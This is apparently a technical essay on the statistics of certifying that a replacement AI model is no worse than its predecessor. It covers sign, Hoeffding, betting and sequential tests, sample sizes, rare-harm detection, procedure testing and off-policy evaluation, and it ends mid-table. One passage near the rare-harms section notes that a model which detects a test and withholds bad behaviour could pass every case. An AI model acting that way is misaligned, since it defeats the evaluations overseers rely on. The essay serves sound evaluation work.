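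The two abstentions result from wide margins and do not imply that the evidence for the candidate is weak. Hoeffding's margin is 8.2 standard errors and the empirical Bernstein margin is 4.5, compared with 1.645 for the normal approximation. These two margins must be wide enough for the worst case because both inequalities hold for every distribution of differences within the range, including graded scores with rare, severe losses. The sign test can be much less conservative and keep its guarantee because it also uses the fact that a pass/fail difference is always −1, 0 or +1.

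The number of wins required by the sign test and the normal approximation differs by only one, as expected with 90 disagreements. This difference comes from approximation error. A model with 53 wins passes the normal test, although a fair coin gives 53 or more heads in 90 flips about 5.7% of the time, which is slightly above δ.

For pass/fail scores with zero tolerance, the sign test is probably the best default because its error level is exact and it has almost as much power here as the normal approximation. The team has to choose a test before seeing the results, because computing all four and acting on the most favourable one can raise the error level above δ.

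### A candidate that defeats the t-test

Graded scores can make the normal approximation fail badly. Suppose a candidate's answers are slightly better than the incumbent's on 99.8% of tasks, by 0.001 each, but on the other 0.2% it does something disastrous, such as deleting the user's files, and loses a full point. Its true improvement is

0.998 × 0.001 − 0.002 × 1 = −0.001.

The candidate is worse than the incumbent, so with zero tolerance a valid test at δ = 0.05 may approve it at most 5% of the time.

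The probability that 500 tasks include no disaster is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, all 500 differences are +0.001, so their average is 0.001 and their standard deviation is zero. The t-test's margin is then also zero, so the lower bound is 0.001 and the replacement passes. The test's false approval rate is therefore at least about 37%.

The test can fail even when the differences are not exactly equal, which may make the problem harder to notice. In the lecture slides *Uniformity of the t-Test*, Canay (2021) adds a little random noise to a similar example so that no two observations are equal, and the test still fails.

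The sign test does even worse on this candidate because it counts wins and losses without measuring their size. In a typical sample, the candidate wins 499 tasks and loses one, so it passes the test practically every time. The test's guarantee relies on wins and losses being the same size, which is true of pass/fail scores but not of these.

The two bounds that looked too conservative in the earlier example give the right result here. With 500 differences of +0.001, the empirical Bernstein bound is −0.034, because its last term remains even when the sample variance is zero. The Hoeffding bound is −0.108.

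More data would solve the problem for this candidate, since a sample of several thousand tasks almost always includes some disasters. But no sample size is large enough for every candidate. *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level*, a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, gives a counterexample for any sample size n and any probability c below 1. The difference is +p with probability 1 − p and −(1 − p) with probability p, where p = 1 − c^(1/n). The true improvement is zero, yet with probability c the sample contains no loss and the t-test finds a significant gain. For 500 tasks and c = 0.95, the loss occurs on about one task in 10,000.

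The t-test's worst-case error is therefore 100% at every sample size, even for differences between −1 and 1. *On the T-test* (2020) likewise concludes that the test can mislead with large samples of bounded data. Romano (2004) reports in *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems* that assuming symmetric distributions on a fixed range does not fully restore the guarantee either.

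Canay traces the t-test's failure in the example to extreme skewness, and shows that its error level still approaches δ across any family of distributions whose tails are not too heavy relative to their standard deviation. Many evaluations probably meet this condition, but the certification data cannot confirm it, because 500 tasks can all be loss-free even when rare disasters are possible. Milder skewness matters less, and mainly in small samples. In simulations with scores between 0 and 1, *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) found that the t-test's error exceeded the stated level for a skewed distribution and for a uniform one when observations were few.

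Every method needs some limit on the scores. A 1956 theorem of Bahadur and Savage, proved in the Chicago notes, shows that when scores have no known limits, no test with error level δ has power above δ against any alternative. Every valid test is then no more useful than one that ignores the data, because a sufficiently rare and large loss could make any candidate worse than the incumbent while leaving almost every sample unchanged.

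### Testing by betting

A more recent method keeps the exact guarantee for graded scores and wastes less of the data. It treats the test as a series of bets against the claim that the candidate is not good enough.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a simple version for pass/fail scores. The team starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and goes through the tasks one at a time. On every task where the models disagree, it bets half its current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss multiplies it by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The team approves the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. If the first disagreement is a loss, the candidate needs ten straight wins after it.

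If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the wealth cannot grow on average. For graded scores and any tolerance, the wealth after n tasks is the running product

Kₙ = (1 + λ₁(D₁ + ε)) × (1 + λ₂(D₂ + ε)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Dₙ + ε)).

The stake λᵢ determines how much of the wealth is at risk on task i. The team may use earlier results to choose it, but not Dᵢ. The stake must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − ε) so that even the worst possible difference, −1, cannot make the wealth negative. If the candidate is worse than allowed, the expected value of Dᵢ + ε is below zero, so each factor has an expected value of at most 1.

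*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops this product into a general method for bounded scores. Like Hoeffding's bound, the method requires a known range. The differences need not be identically distributed, as long as each has the same expected value given the results before it.

The wealth is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the candidate is not good enough. A large e-value would rarely occur in that case, so it is evidence for the candidate.

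### Why the team may stop early

An ordinary test is valid only if the team looks at the results once, after a number of tasks it fixed in advance. Looking repeatedly and stopping at the first favourable result raises the chance of approving a candidate by luck. Suppose the team applies the 5% normal test after 500 tasks and again after 1,000, and approves a candidate that passes either time. A candidate exactly at the limit then has about an 8% chance of approval, rather than 5%. If the team kept looking indefinitely, it would eventually approve that candidate.

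The betting test allows a look after every task. The reason is Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939:

Pr( Kₙ reaches 1/δ for some n ) ≤ δ.

A team could test a bad candidate many times, using fresh tasks each time and stopping whenever the wealth reaches 20. No stopping rule can make unfavourable bets profitable, so the average final wealth would be at most 1. The wealth can therefore reach 20 in at most 5% of the tests, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above 1.

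The team can also stop at any time without approving the replacement, because abstaining is never a false approval. If the planned tasks run out when the wealth is 12, the team can collect more and continue betting. That would invalidate a fixed-sample test.

*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) warns that a number can be a valid e-value at each fixed time and still mislead a team that stops when the number happens to be high. The running product avoids this problem because each factor is a fair or unfavourable bet given everything before it.

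A test that lets the team stop at any time needs a longer run of wins to reach the same significance level. Five straight wins pass the sign test at the 5% level if the team decided in advance to stop after five disagreements, while the betting test with half stakes requires eight. Higher stakes would reduce the number of straight wins needed, but a single loss would then wipe out most of the wealth.

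The stakes do not affect the guarantee, but they strongly affect power. With half stakes, making up for one loss takes 1.7 wins, so the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, yet its wealth will usually shrink before it gets near 20. With a stake of 0.2, the best fixed stake for this candidate, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 150 disagreements.

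Since the team doesn't know the right stake in advance, practical methods adjust it during the test. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend smaller stakes as the observed variance rises. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) in effect divides the initial wealth among many stakes, so that the ones that do well come to make up most of the total.

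The betting framework also explains why the older bounds are so wide. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of it. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that the odds in Hoeffding's version are usually worse than fair even for a candidate exactly at the limit, so some evidence is lost on every task. The running product above has exactly fair odds at that point. In their simulations, the betting intervals were much narrower than the Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein intervals when the scores had low variance and were skewed. All the methods performed about equally well on coin-like scores with the highest possible variance.

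The betting test also works on the candidate for which the t-test failed. With zero tolerance, a gain of 0.001 can multiply the wealth by at most 1.001, so after 500 tasks without a disaster the wealth is at most 1.65. Reaching 20 would take about 3,000 such tasks in a row, and the candidate has only a 0.25% chance of a run that long.

### How much early stopping saves

Early stopping can considerably reduce the number of examples an evaluation needs. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) simulated replacement decisions using results from the Open VLM Leaderboard, which compares models that process both images and text. They drew 100 pairs from the top 15 models and treated one model in each pair as the incumbent. The evaluation stopped when the other model was at least 2 points better with 95% confidence, or when such an improvement had become unlikely.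 On average, it used 63% as many examples as a fixed-sample test.

Their method uses group sequential testing, a technique from clinical trials, rather than a betting test. The team plans a fixed number of looks at the data and applies the same threshold at each one, stricter than it would be for a single look. The method relies on the normal approximation, so it has the same weakness with rare, severe losses. Some of the 37% saving comes from giving up on hopeless candidates. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, but that part of the saving is little evidence of how quickly the method approves good candidates.

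The saving depends heavily on the size of the difference between the models. In a separate experiment with 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50, Arviv and colleagues stopped each comparison as soon as either model was significantly better. This usually saved at least 60% of the examples when the models differed by more than 2 points. When the difference was under 1.2 points, the comparison typically used the whole data set and was still inconclusive.

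ZayxShawn tested the betting rule on small language models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, that improve themselves by editing their own instructions. The instructions initially contained one harmful line, so exactly one large improvement was available. The models solved up to 40 grade-school math problems to evaluate each edit. A rule that kept every edit with a higher score accepted about three edits per run, but 30 to 42% of them brought no gain on a separate set of 120 problems. The betting rule accepted only the real improvement in all five runs, and the smaller model needed 18% fewer pairs of answers (1,712 instead of 2,080).

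An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems made the same correct decisions in this experiment, so the improvement was too large to reveal whether betting is more accurate. When ZayxShawn made the harmful line milder, the available gain fell to about 18 points. The betting rule gained 14 of those points on average, while the rule that kept every edit that raised the score gained 18. The guarantee applies to each proposed edit separately, not to a whole run of edits.

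Early stopping matters most when people grade the answers. Zhou and colleagues have a language model predict how each comparison will turn out, then ask people to label only some of the prompts, one at a time, until a betting test reaches a decision. Each label corrects the model's prediction, and the correction gets more weight if the prompt was unlikely to be selected.

Zhou and colleagues show that choosing mostly the prompts about which the predicting model is unsure can slow the test. Suppose the model is 99% confident that only the candidate answers a prompt correctly, so people rarely label that prompt. If they do label it and find that only the incumbent was right, the heavily weighted correction causes a huge loss. The stakes must be low enough that this loss would not wipe out the wealth, so the wealth grows slowly even if no such loss occurs. In their experiments, the standard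 way of favouring uncertain prompts needed more labels as the model's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their design selects each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction, and it needed fewer labels in total than any other method they tried.

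## How much data an approval needs, and when no test can help

A team can calculate how many certification tasks it needs before running any. The number depends mainly on the candidate's headroom, Δ + ε, which is how far its true improvement, Δ, lies above the worst value allowed, −ε. With a tolerance of 1 point, a candidate that is truly 2 points better has a headroom of 3 points.

Hoeffding's bound subtracts r = √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) from the observed gain, so the test approves when D̄ is above −ε + r. On average D̄ equals Δ, which means that the test misses a good candidate only if bad luck lowers D̄ by at least Δ + ε − r. Hoeffding's inequality limits bad luck as well as good, and puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−n(Δ + ε − r)²/2). Let β be the probability of missing the candidate that the team is willing to accept, so that power is 1 − β. Setting the exponential equal to β and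 solving for n gives

n = 2 ( √ln(1/δ) + √ln(1/β) )² / (Δ + ε)².

With δ = 0.05 and power of 80%, n is about 18/(Δ + ε)².

For pass/fail scores, the normal approximation gives a much smaller number. Let d be the rate of disagreement, the share of tasks that only one of the two models passes. The standard error of the observed gain is then √((d − Δ²)/n). To pass, the observed gain has to be z_δ standard errors above −ε, and for power of 1 − β its average has to be another z_β standard errors above that. So

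n = (z_δ + z_β)² (d − Δ²) / (Δ + ε)².

With δ = 0.05 and power of 80%, the two multipliers are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18. The table gives the approximate number of tasks needed with these settings and a tolerance of zero.

| True gain | Hoeffding | Paired test, 10% disagreement | Paired test, 40% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 180,000 | 6,200 | 24,700 |
| 3 points | 20,000 | 680 | 2,700 |
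| 10 points | 1,800 | 56 | 240 |

Halving the headroom roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. A stricter error level has a smaller effect, since lowering δ from 5% to 1% adds only 62% to the paired test's requirement. The accuracy of the two models enters the formula only through how often they disagree. In the running example, with 9% disagreement and a true gain of 3 points, about 610 tasks would be enough for 80% power.

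The Hoeffding column is pessimistic because it guarantees the power even for the noisiest possible scores. With 9% disagreement, the Hoeffding test would reach 80% power for a 3-point gain at about 8,100 tasks rather than 20,000, but 8,100 is still 13 times what the paired test needs. The smallest entry in the table, 56 tasks, is slightly too low. If the gain is 10 points and the models disagree on 10% of tasks, the candidate wins every disagreement, and the exact sign test needs five wins to approve it. Getting five wins with 80% probability takes 66 tasks.

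Before the test, the team knows neither Δ nor d. It can estimate d from development data and set Δ to the smallest gain worth deploying. A bad guess reduces the test's power but doesn't change its error level.

### Candidates at the edge of the tolerance

A candidate exactly at the tolerance has no headroom, so the formulas divide by zero and no number of tasks is enough. The normal test approves such a candidate about 5% of the time, whether it uses 100 tasks or a million. In the running example, Hoeffding's test would approve it only if the observed gain were 8.2 standard errors above the true gain, which in practice never happens.

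This matters most when the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and has some other advantage, such as a lower price. With zero tolerance, a valid test will almost always turn the candidate down, so the team has to accept some possible loss to get it approved.

Suppose a team has 1,000 tasks and the candidate and fallback disagree on 10% of them, so that the standard error is 1 point. With zero tolerance, a candidate that is truly 1 point better has a 26% chance of approval. A tolerance of 2 points raises this to 91%, but it also raises the chance of approving a candidate that is truly 1 point worse from 0.4% to 26%. Approving the worse candidate no longer counts as an error, because its loss is within the tolerance. Widening the tolerance is therefore a reasonable way to gain power only if the team really would accept the loss.

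### When every slice has to pass

An average gain can hide a loss for one language or customer group. To prevent this, a team can set a fixed list of slices and approve the candidate only if it passes a separate non-inferiority test on each.

Each of these tests can use the full error level δ, however many slices there are, because the candidate is approved only if it passes on every slice. If it is worse than allowed on some slice, it can be approved only if that slice's own test wrongly passes it, which happens with probability at most δ. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. A team needs to divide δ among the tests when any one pass is enough for approval, as when it tests several candidates and deploys whichever passes.

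Power still falls as slices are added, because an unlucky result on any one of them can block a good candidate. In the simulations described earlier, with a tolerance of 2 points, Zhang and colleagues also tested a candidate that was truly 1 point better on every slice. The table shows how often the exact test approved it.

| Tasks per slice | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
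| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing δ by the number of slices, as many teams would out of habit, lowered the value in the middle row to 16% for 8 slices and to zero for 32.

Testing K slices changes ln(1/β) in the Hoeffding formula to ln(K/β), which grows slowly with K. For 32 slices at the usual settings, each slice needs about 76% more tasks than a single slice tested alone. But every slice needs its own tasks, so the total is 56 times what a single slice would need.

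The formula covers the worst case, in which random variation on each slice is independent of the others. If results rise and fall together across slices, the candidate has fewer separate chances to fail. When Zhang and colleagues made all 32 slices share the same random variation, the approval rate with 512 tasks per slice rose from 24% to 96%. The error rate stayed within its limit in both cases.

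The handwritten-digit experiment described earlier, in which the test never approved an update, shows how quickly dividing a data set into slices leaves too few examples in each. Zhang and colleagues had 1,797 images and set aside 360 for certification, or about 36 per digit. With so few, Hoeffding's bound subtracts about 41 points from the observed gain. Reducing that margin to the tolerance of 3 points would take about 6,658 images per digit, or more than 66,000 in all.

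Even that would not give useful power. If the bound subtracts 3 points and the tolerance is also 3 points, a candidate passes when its observed difference is zero or more. A candidate that is truly equal to the incumbent would pass only about half the time on each digit. Reaching 80% power across all ten digits would take about 30,600 images per digit, by the formula above.

A test that uses the rate of disagreement would need far fewer images. If the two networks disagreed on 4% of images and the digits were independent, about 600 images per digit would give an equally good candidate an 80% chance of approval. This is 17 times as many as Zhang and colleagues had, so a better formula would probably not have given their experiment enough power.

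A small evaluation can also raise a false alarm. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) audited methods for training a language model on its own answers, and they list seven measurement failures that would each have led them to a wrong conclusion. One was an underpowered safety probe, which suggested that self-training had lowered the model's refusal rate by 10 points. They recommend calculating how large the probe needs to be before running it, at an extra cost of $2.

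On a probe of 50 prompts, the exact sign test at the 5% level cannot detect a drop unless at least five prompts change, which is 10 points, even if every change is in the same direction. The true drop has to be about 13 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Finding no significant change on a safety probe of this size is therefore very weak evidence that a candidate is safe to deploy.

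The amount of data needed also depends on the measure. Xu and colleagues found that counting the problems a model gains and loses has roughly a tenth of the power of comparing average accuracy, and that a pilot with 112 problems could not settle the comparison they wanted to make.

### Scores with no limit

More data cannot help when scores have no known limit, unlike in the cases so far. This follows from the 1956 theorem of Bahadur and Savage mentioned earlier, and a short calculation shows why.

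Take any good candidate and imagine a bad twin. On each task, the twin suffers a loss of size M with a tiny probability η, and otherwise its scores follow the same distribution as the good candidate's. If M is large enough, the twin is worse than allowed, so a valid test approves it with probability at most δ. But the twin gets through all n tasks without a loss with probability (1 − η)ⁿ, and the team's data are then no different from the good candidate's. The test must therefore approve the twin with a probability of at least (1 − η)ⁿ times its power for the good candidate. It follows that

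power ≤ δ / (1 − η)ⁿ.

If scores have no limit, η can be as small as we like, because a larger M makes up for it. With 1,000 tasks and η of one in a million, a loss of just over 30,000 would cancel an average gain of 0.03, and power can be at most 5.005%. As η approaches zero, this upper bound on power approaches δ.

When differences cannot fall below −1, M is at most 1, so the twin has to fail much more often. To cancel a gain of 3 points with zero tolerance, η must be about 2.9%. By the inequality, a test valid for every distribution in this range then needs at least 94 tasks for 80% power. At 1,000 tasks, the inequality no longer limits power.

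Response time, running cost and revenue per user have no natural limit. A team can cap such a measure before the test, for instance by counting every response slower than a minute as one minute. The test then works, but its guarantee covers only the capped measure, so a ten-minute delay counts the same as a one-minute delay.

### Improvements the benchmark does not cover

Another limit applies even to pass/fail scores. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) place a benchmark's questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, with gaps between neighbouring questions. They ask whether a test can detect an improvement that covers only part of the scale.

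The answer depends on the width of the largest gap. If the improvement is wider than that gap, it must affect at least one question, and a team that runs each question often enough will eventually detect it. A narrower improvement, or one of equal width, may affect no question, and in that worst case the power of the best possible test is exactly the error level, however many times the team runs each question.

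An improvement inside a gap leaves the model's pass rate on every benchmark question unchanged, so the data have the same distribution as they would with no improvement. The total variation distance between the two cases is therefore zero, and no test can do better than approving at random with probability δ.

Repeated runs reduce the noise in each question's score, but only new questions can close a gap. Sun and colleagues wrote an algorithm that rewrites existing questions to a chosen difficulty. Adding three such questions to a benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21 to 39%.

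The theorem describes a worst case that may be uncommon for difficulty, because a model that improves at one level of difficulty will probably improve somewhat just above and below it. But the argument also applies to other kinds of gap, and some are more worrying. A benchmark in English may miss an improvement or a loss in Swahili. Missing a loss is more dangerous, because the test can then approve a candidate that is worse over the whole population of tasks.

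### Harms too rare to observe

Some harms are serious enough to matter at one in 10,000 uses, and a candidate will usually get through an ordinary benchmark without showing any. Suppose the true rate of harm is p and the test prompts are independent. The probability of seeing no harm in n prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A team that approves a model only after n prompts with no failures will approve one with failure rate p with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep that probability at or below δ when p is the highest failure rate the team will accept, it needs n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p), or about 3/p for δ = 0.05. At that δ, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean prompts, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995, and one in a million takes about 3 million.

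The same arithmetic limits what a test with no failures can show. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, can at best show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.57%. Xu and colleagues make the same point about capabilities, noting that a model that fails a problem 128 times in a row may still solve it in up to 2.3% of attempts.

A team can use the clean-prompt rule to approve a replacement without knowing how often the incumbent causes harm. The incumbent's rate of harm cannot be below zero, so if the candidate's rate is below ε, the increase must be below ε as well. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, the team can approve the candidate after 2,995 clean prompts.

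The rule has poor power, however. A candidate with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit of 1%, gets through 299 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time. To approve it with 80% probability at the same error level, a team needs roughly 1,900 prompts and must allow up to 12 failures.

Kaur measures the evidence from a clean result by comparing how probable that result is under a high rate of harm and under a rate half as large. With 520 prompts and a high rate of 0.1%, a clean result is 0.77 times as probable under the high rate as under the low one, so it is only weak evidence against the high rate. If a laboratory can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds in favour of the high rate when that rate is below about 14 in a million. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small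 for rare, catastrophic ones.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the harm is common. Kaur calculates that with 520 prompts and a high rate of 1%, the evidence from a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as the evidence from one observed failure. When the high rate is below about 0.13%, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

These limits apply to prompts that produce harm at a low rate. Skilled attackers can raise the rate, and then far fewer attempts are needed. In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark on which a dangerous model fails once in 1,000. A high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test, because if the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would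 provide no evidence of safety.

All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. A model that detects a test and withholds bad behaviour can pass every case for that same reason, so a larger benchmark adds little evidence about how it will behave in use.

### Testing the procedure that trains models

A replacement test applies to one frozen model, but companies retrain their models regularly. Although approving the training procedure once would save the work of testing every model it produces, justifying that approval is a much harder problem.

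Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, study tests that treat a training procedure as a black box. The team may run the procedure as often as it likes, on any data it chooses, but it learns about the procedure only from the models that come out. The quantity of interest is the average improvement of one procedure over another across all the training sets they might receive. Call it Δ_A, and let Δ_max be the largest improvement that any model could have over any other on the same population. If each training set has t examples and the team has N examples altogether, every valid test satisfies

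power ≤ δ × (1 + Δ_A / Δ_max)^(N/t),

apart from a correction that is negligible when N is large.

The average improvement, Δ_A, is at most the largest possible improvement, Δ_max. So if a team has only enough data for one training set, its test has power of at most 2δ, or 10% at the usual error level of δ = 5%, even if the new procedure is perfect. When Δ_A is a tenth of Δ_max, 80% power requires at least 29 times as much data as one training set contains.

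The bad twin explains this result too. Here the twin is a procedure that is as good as the new one unless its training set contains a certain rare kind of example, in which case it produces a terrible model. Such examples can be just common enough to cancel the procedure's average improvement. The probability that the team's own N examples include none of them is still (1 + Δ_A/Δ_max)^(−N/t), which gives the bound above. Running the procedure on resampled or invented data doesn't help, because there are infinitely many possible examples and the team can't guess which kind is harmful.

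Luo and Barber tried to exclude such perverse procedures, which are probably rare in practice, with the natural assumption that removing a single training example changes the model's performance only slightly. The bound stayed the same unless the assumption was so strong that all models from the procedure performed almost equally well, in which case testing one of them is enough. They leave open whether some other mild assumption would work.

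The simplest valid test is also nearly the best. It divides the data into separate batches, trains a model on each, tests each model on one fresh example, and counts the errors. Each training run contributes only one observation, so a handful of runs gives a very small sample.

Results can vary widely between runs of the same training method. For one self-training method, Xu and colleagues computed how many problems the model stopped solving for each one it started solving. The ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 depending only on the random seed, so the seed determined whether training did more good than harm. Approving one model from such a procedure is therefore little evidence about the next one.

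### Testing a procedure in many simulated worlds

In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025), a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes testing the training procedure anyway, meaning the code that trains and aligns a model. The team builds many simulated environments, each with different synthetic training data and simulated people. In each one, it runs the code from the beginning, releases the resulting model into the simulation and checks for failure. A small program defines failure, which could be unfair treatment, a malicious user causing a catastrophe, or the AI taking control.

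If the environments are random draws from some distribution, the calculation for clean prompts also applies here. If a procedure succeeds in all 299 of 299 environments, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of environments from the same distribution. Each environment requires a complete training run, so the test takes a huge amount of compute, and Kalai acknowledges that efficiency is an open problem. Luo and Barber's bound suggests that any test that treats the procedure as a black box would need much of that compute.

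In simulation, a team can let a disaster run its course, which nobody can do in the real world. But the guarantee covers the real world only if the real world could plausibly be a draw from the same distribution as the simulated environments. Kalai argues for using many varied environments because one detailed simulation offers no guarantee if it is wrong, while a broad range may still catch the problem. This is a reasonable argument that the real world is plausibly such a draw, but the theorem does not prove it.

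No published paper seems to set out the proposal in full. Kalai said in the talk that there was none, and that the idea was loosely based on a 2021 paper from his time at Microsoft Research, which he did not name. It may be *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, first posted in 2020). That paper is about learning from several data sets, each from a different domain, where the domains are drawn at random. For example, a road-sign classifier trained on images from several US states should also work in states missing from its training data. The paper uses a distribution over environments, but it covers how to learn across them, not how to certify a training procedure.

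*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) probably offers the closest published theory. Its test evaluates a fixed model, not a procedure, on a random sample of requirements. Each requirement has its own error measure, distribution of examples and acceptable error level. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit collisions in hazardous situations and another might limit departures from normal human driving. The test accepts the model only if its observed error is within the acceptable level on every sampled requirement.

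To have 95% confidence that the model exceeds the acceptable level by more than 10 points on at most 1% of all requirements, a team using the theorem needs 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in total. That is about twice the 299 requirements above because, in the worst case, 35 examples reveal a violation only about half the time.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that the certificate limits false acceptance but does not guarantee that good models are accepted. With these numbers, it would accept very few of them. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% on every requirement, where 20% is acceptable. With 35 examples per requirement, it would fail about 2% of the requirements by chance, so its probability of passing all 600 is less than one in 100,000. With 200 examples per requirement, the model would pass almost every time, but the test would need 120,000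 examples.

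## Testing a new policy on records of the old one

Every test described so far requires running the candidate on the certification tasks, which is sometimes too dangerous or expensive. A new rule for dosing insulin could injure a patient, and an advertising policy can only be tried on real customers. The team then has to judge the candidate from records of the incumbent's decisions and their outcomes, which researchers call off-policy evaluation.

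A policy gives each action a probability in each situation. A trajectory records the situations, actions and rewards of one complete run. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) treats all of one user's visits to a website as a trajectory, with a reward of 1 for each recommendation the user accepts. A trajectory's return is its total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy's expected return takes the place of a model's expected score.

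### Reweighting the records

Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two adverts. The incumbent shows advert A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The candidate would show A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. In the records of 1,000 visits, 800 visitors saw A and 80 of them clicked, while 200 saw B and 40 clicked. The incumbent's click rate is 12%.

The importance weight of a recorded action is the candidate's probability of taking it divided by the incumbent's:

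w(a) = π_c(a) / π_b(a),

where π_c is the candidate and π_b the incumbent. Advert A has a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and B has a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Counting each click by its weight gives (80 × 0.125 + 40 × 4.5)/1,000 = 0.19. This is the click rate the candidate would have if 10% of visitors click on A and 20% on B.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many sets of records, because the incumbent's probabilities cancel. The incumbent takes action a with probability π_b(a), and the weight multiplies the action's reward by π_c(a)/π_b(a). On average, the action therefore contributes π_c(a) times its expected reward, as it would if the candidate were in use.

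Reweighting makes the estimate noisier because almost all of the 0.19 comes from 40 clicks that each count 4.5 times. The standard deviation of a weighted outcome is 0.88, compared with 0.39 in a direct trial of the candidate, so the 1,000 records give an estimate only about as precise as 200 direct trials would.

The team must also know how likely the incumbent was to choose each action, and the incumbent must sometimes take every action that the candidate would take. If the incumbent always shows A, its records contain no information about B. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that such gaps can only bias the estimate downward when returns cannot be negative. A lower bound then stays valid, but the test loses power. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the records need to cover only the candidate's own behaviour.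 A team may therefore be able to evaluate one candidate on records too limited to find the best policy.

### Why power collapses over many steps

When a policy makes a series of decisions, the weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose there are 20 steps with two possible actions at each. The incumbent takes either action with probability 0.5, while the candidate takes one of them with probability 0.9. Each step at which the incumbent happened to take the candidate's preferred action has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each other step has a weight of 0.2. A trajectory with the preferred action at all 20 steps has a weight of

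1.8²⁰ ≈ 127,000.

The candidate would produce this trajectory 12% of the time, but the incumbent produces it about once in a million runs. A set of 1,000 records will almost certainly not include it, so the estimate will usually be too low. If the trajectory does appear and has a high return, the estimate will be far too high.

A test based on a bound that depends on the range of the scores is valid here, but in practice it too always abstains. With weighted returns between 0 and 127,000 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound subtracts about 4,900 from the average of 1,000 trajectories, although the true value cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 2.4 trillion trajectories.

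A better formula would help only up to a point, because the weighted returns themselves are noisy. Even if every trajectory had a return of 1, the weighted returns would have a standard deviation of about 141. A standard error of 0.05 would then require about 8 million trajectories. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this problem, the "curse of horizon", as one reason bounds from importance weighting are often too conservative.

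Later actions cannot affect an earlier reward, so Theocharous and colleagues usually weight each reward only by the actions up to that step. This lowers the variance of the estimate and keeps it unbiased. If the return in the 20-step example were spread evenly over the steps, the largest possible weighted return would fall from 127,000 to about 14,000, which is still far too large for Hoeffding's bound.

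A larger improvement requires assuming that the current situation contains everything about the past that matters. The team can then weight each reward by how often the new policy reaches that situation relative to the old one, instead of multiplying ratios over the whole history. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the lowest achievable variance then grows polynomially with the number of steps rather than exponentially. But the team usually has to estimate these frequencies, and errors in the estimates can bias the result.

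### Capping the weighted returns

Thomas and colleagues found a way to keep an exact guarantee without paying for the whole range. They replace every weighted return above a cap c with c itself. Capping can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The empirical Bernstein bound then depends on c, not on the largest possible weight:

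L = Ȳ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and V are the average and the sample variance of the capped returns.

Setting the cap c too high makes the last term large, while setting it too low removes much of the candidate's real value from the average. The team must also choose c without the records used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the trajectories to choose it.

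One test of the bound used a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The data were 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps from a mediocre policy, and the goal was a lower bound on the expected return of a somewhat better one. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest in the data was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Capping the weighted returns at about 100 worked best.

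| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
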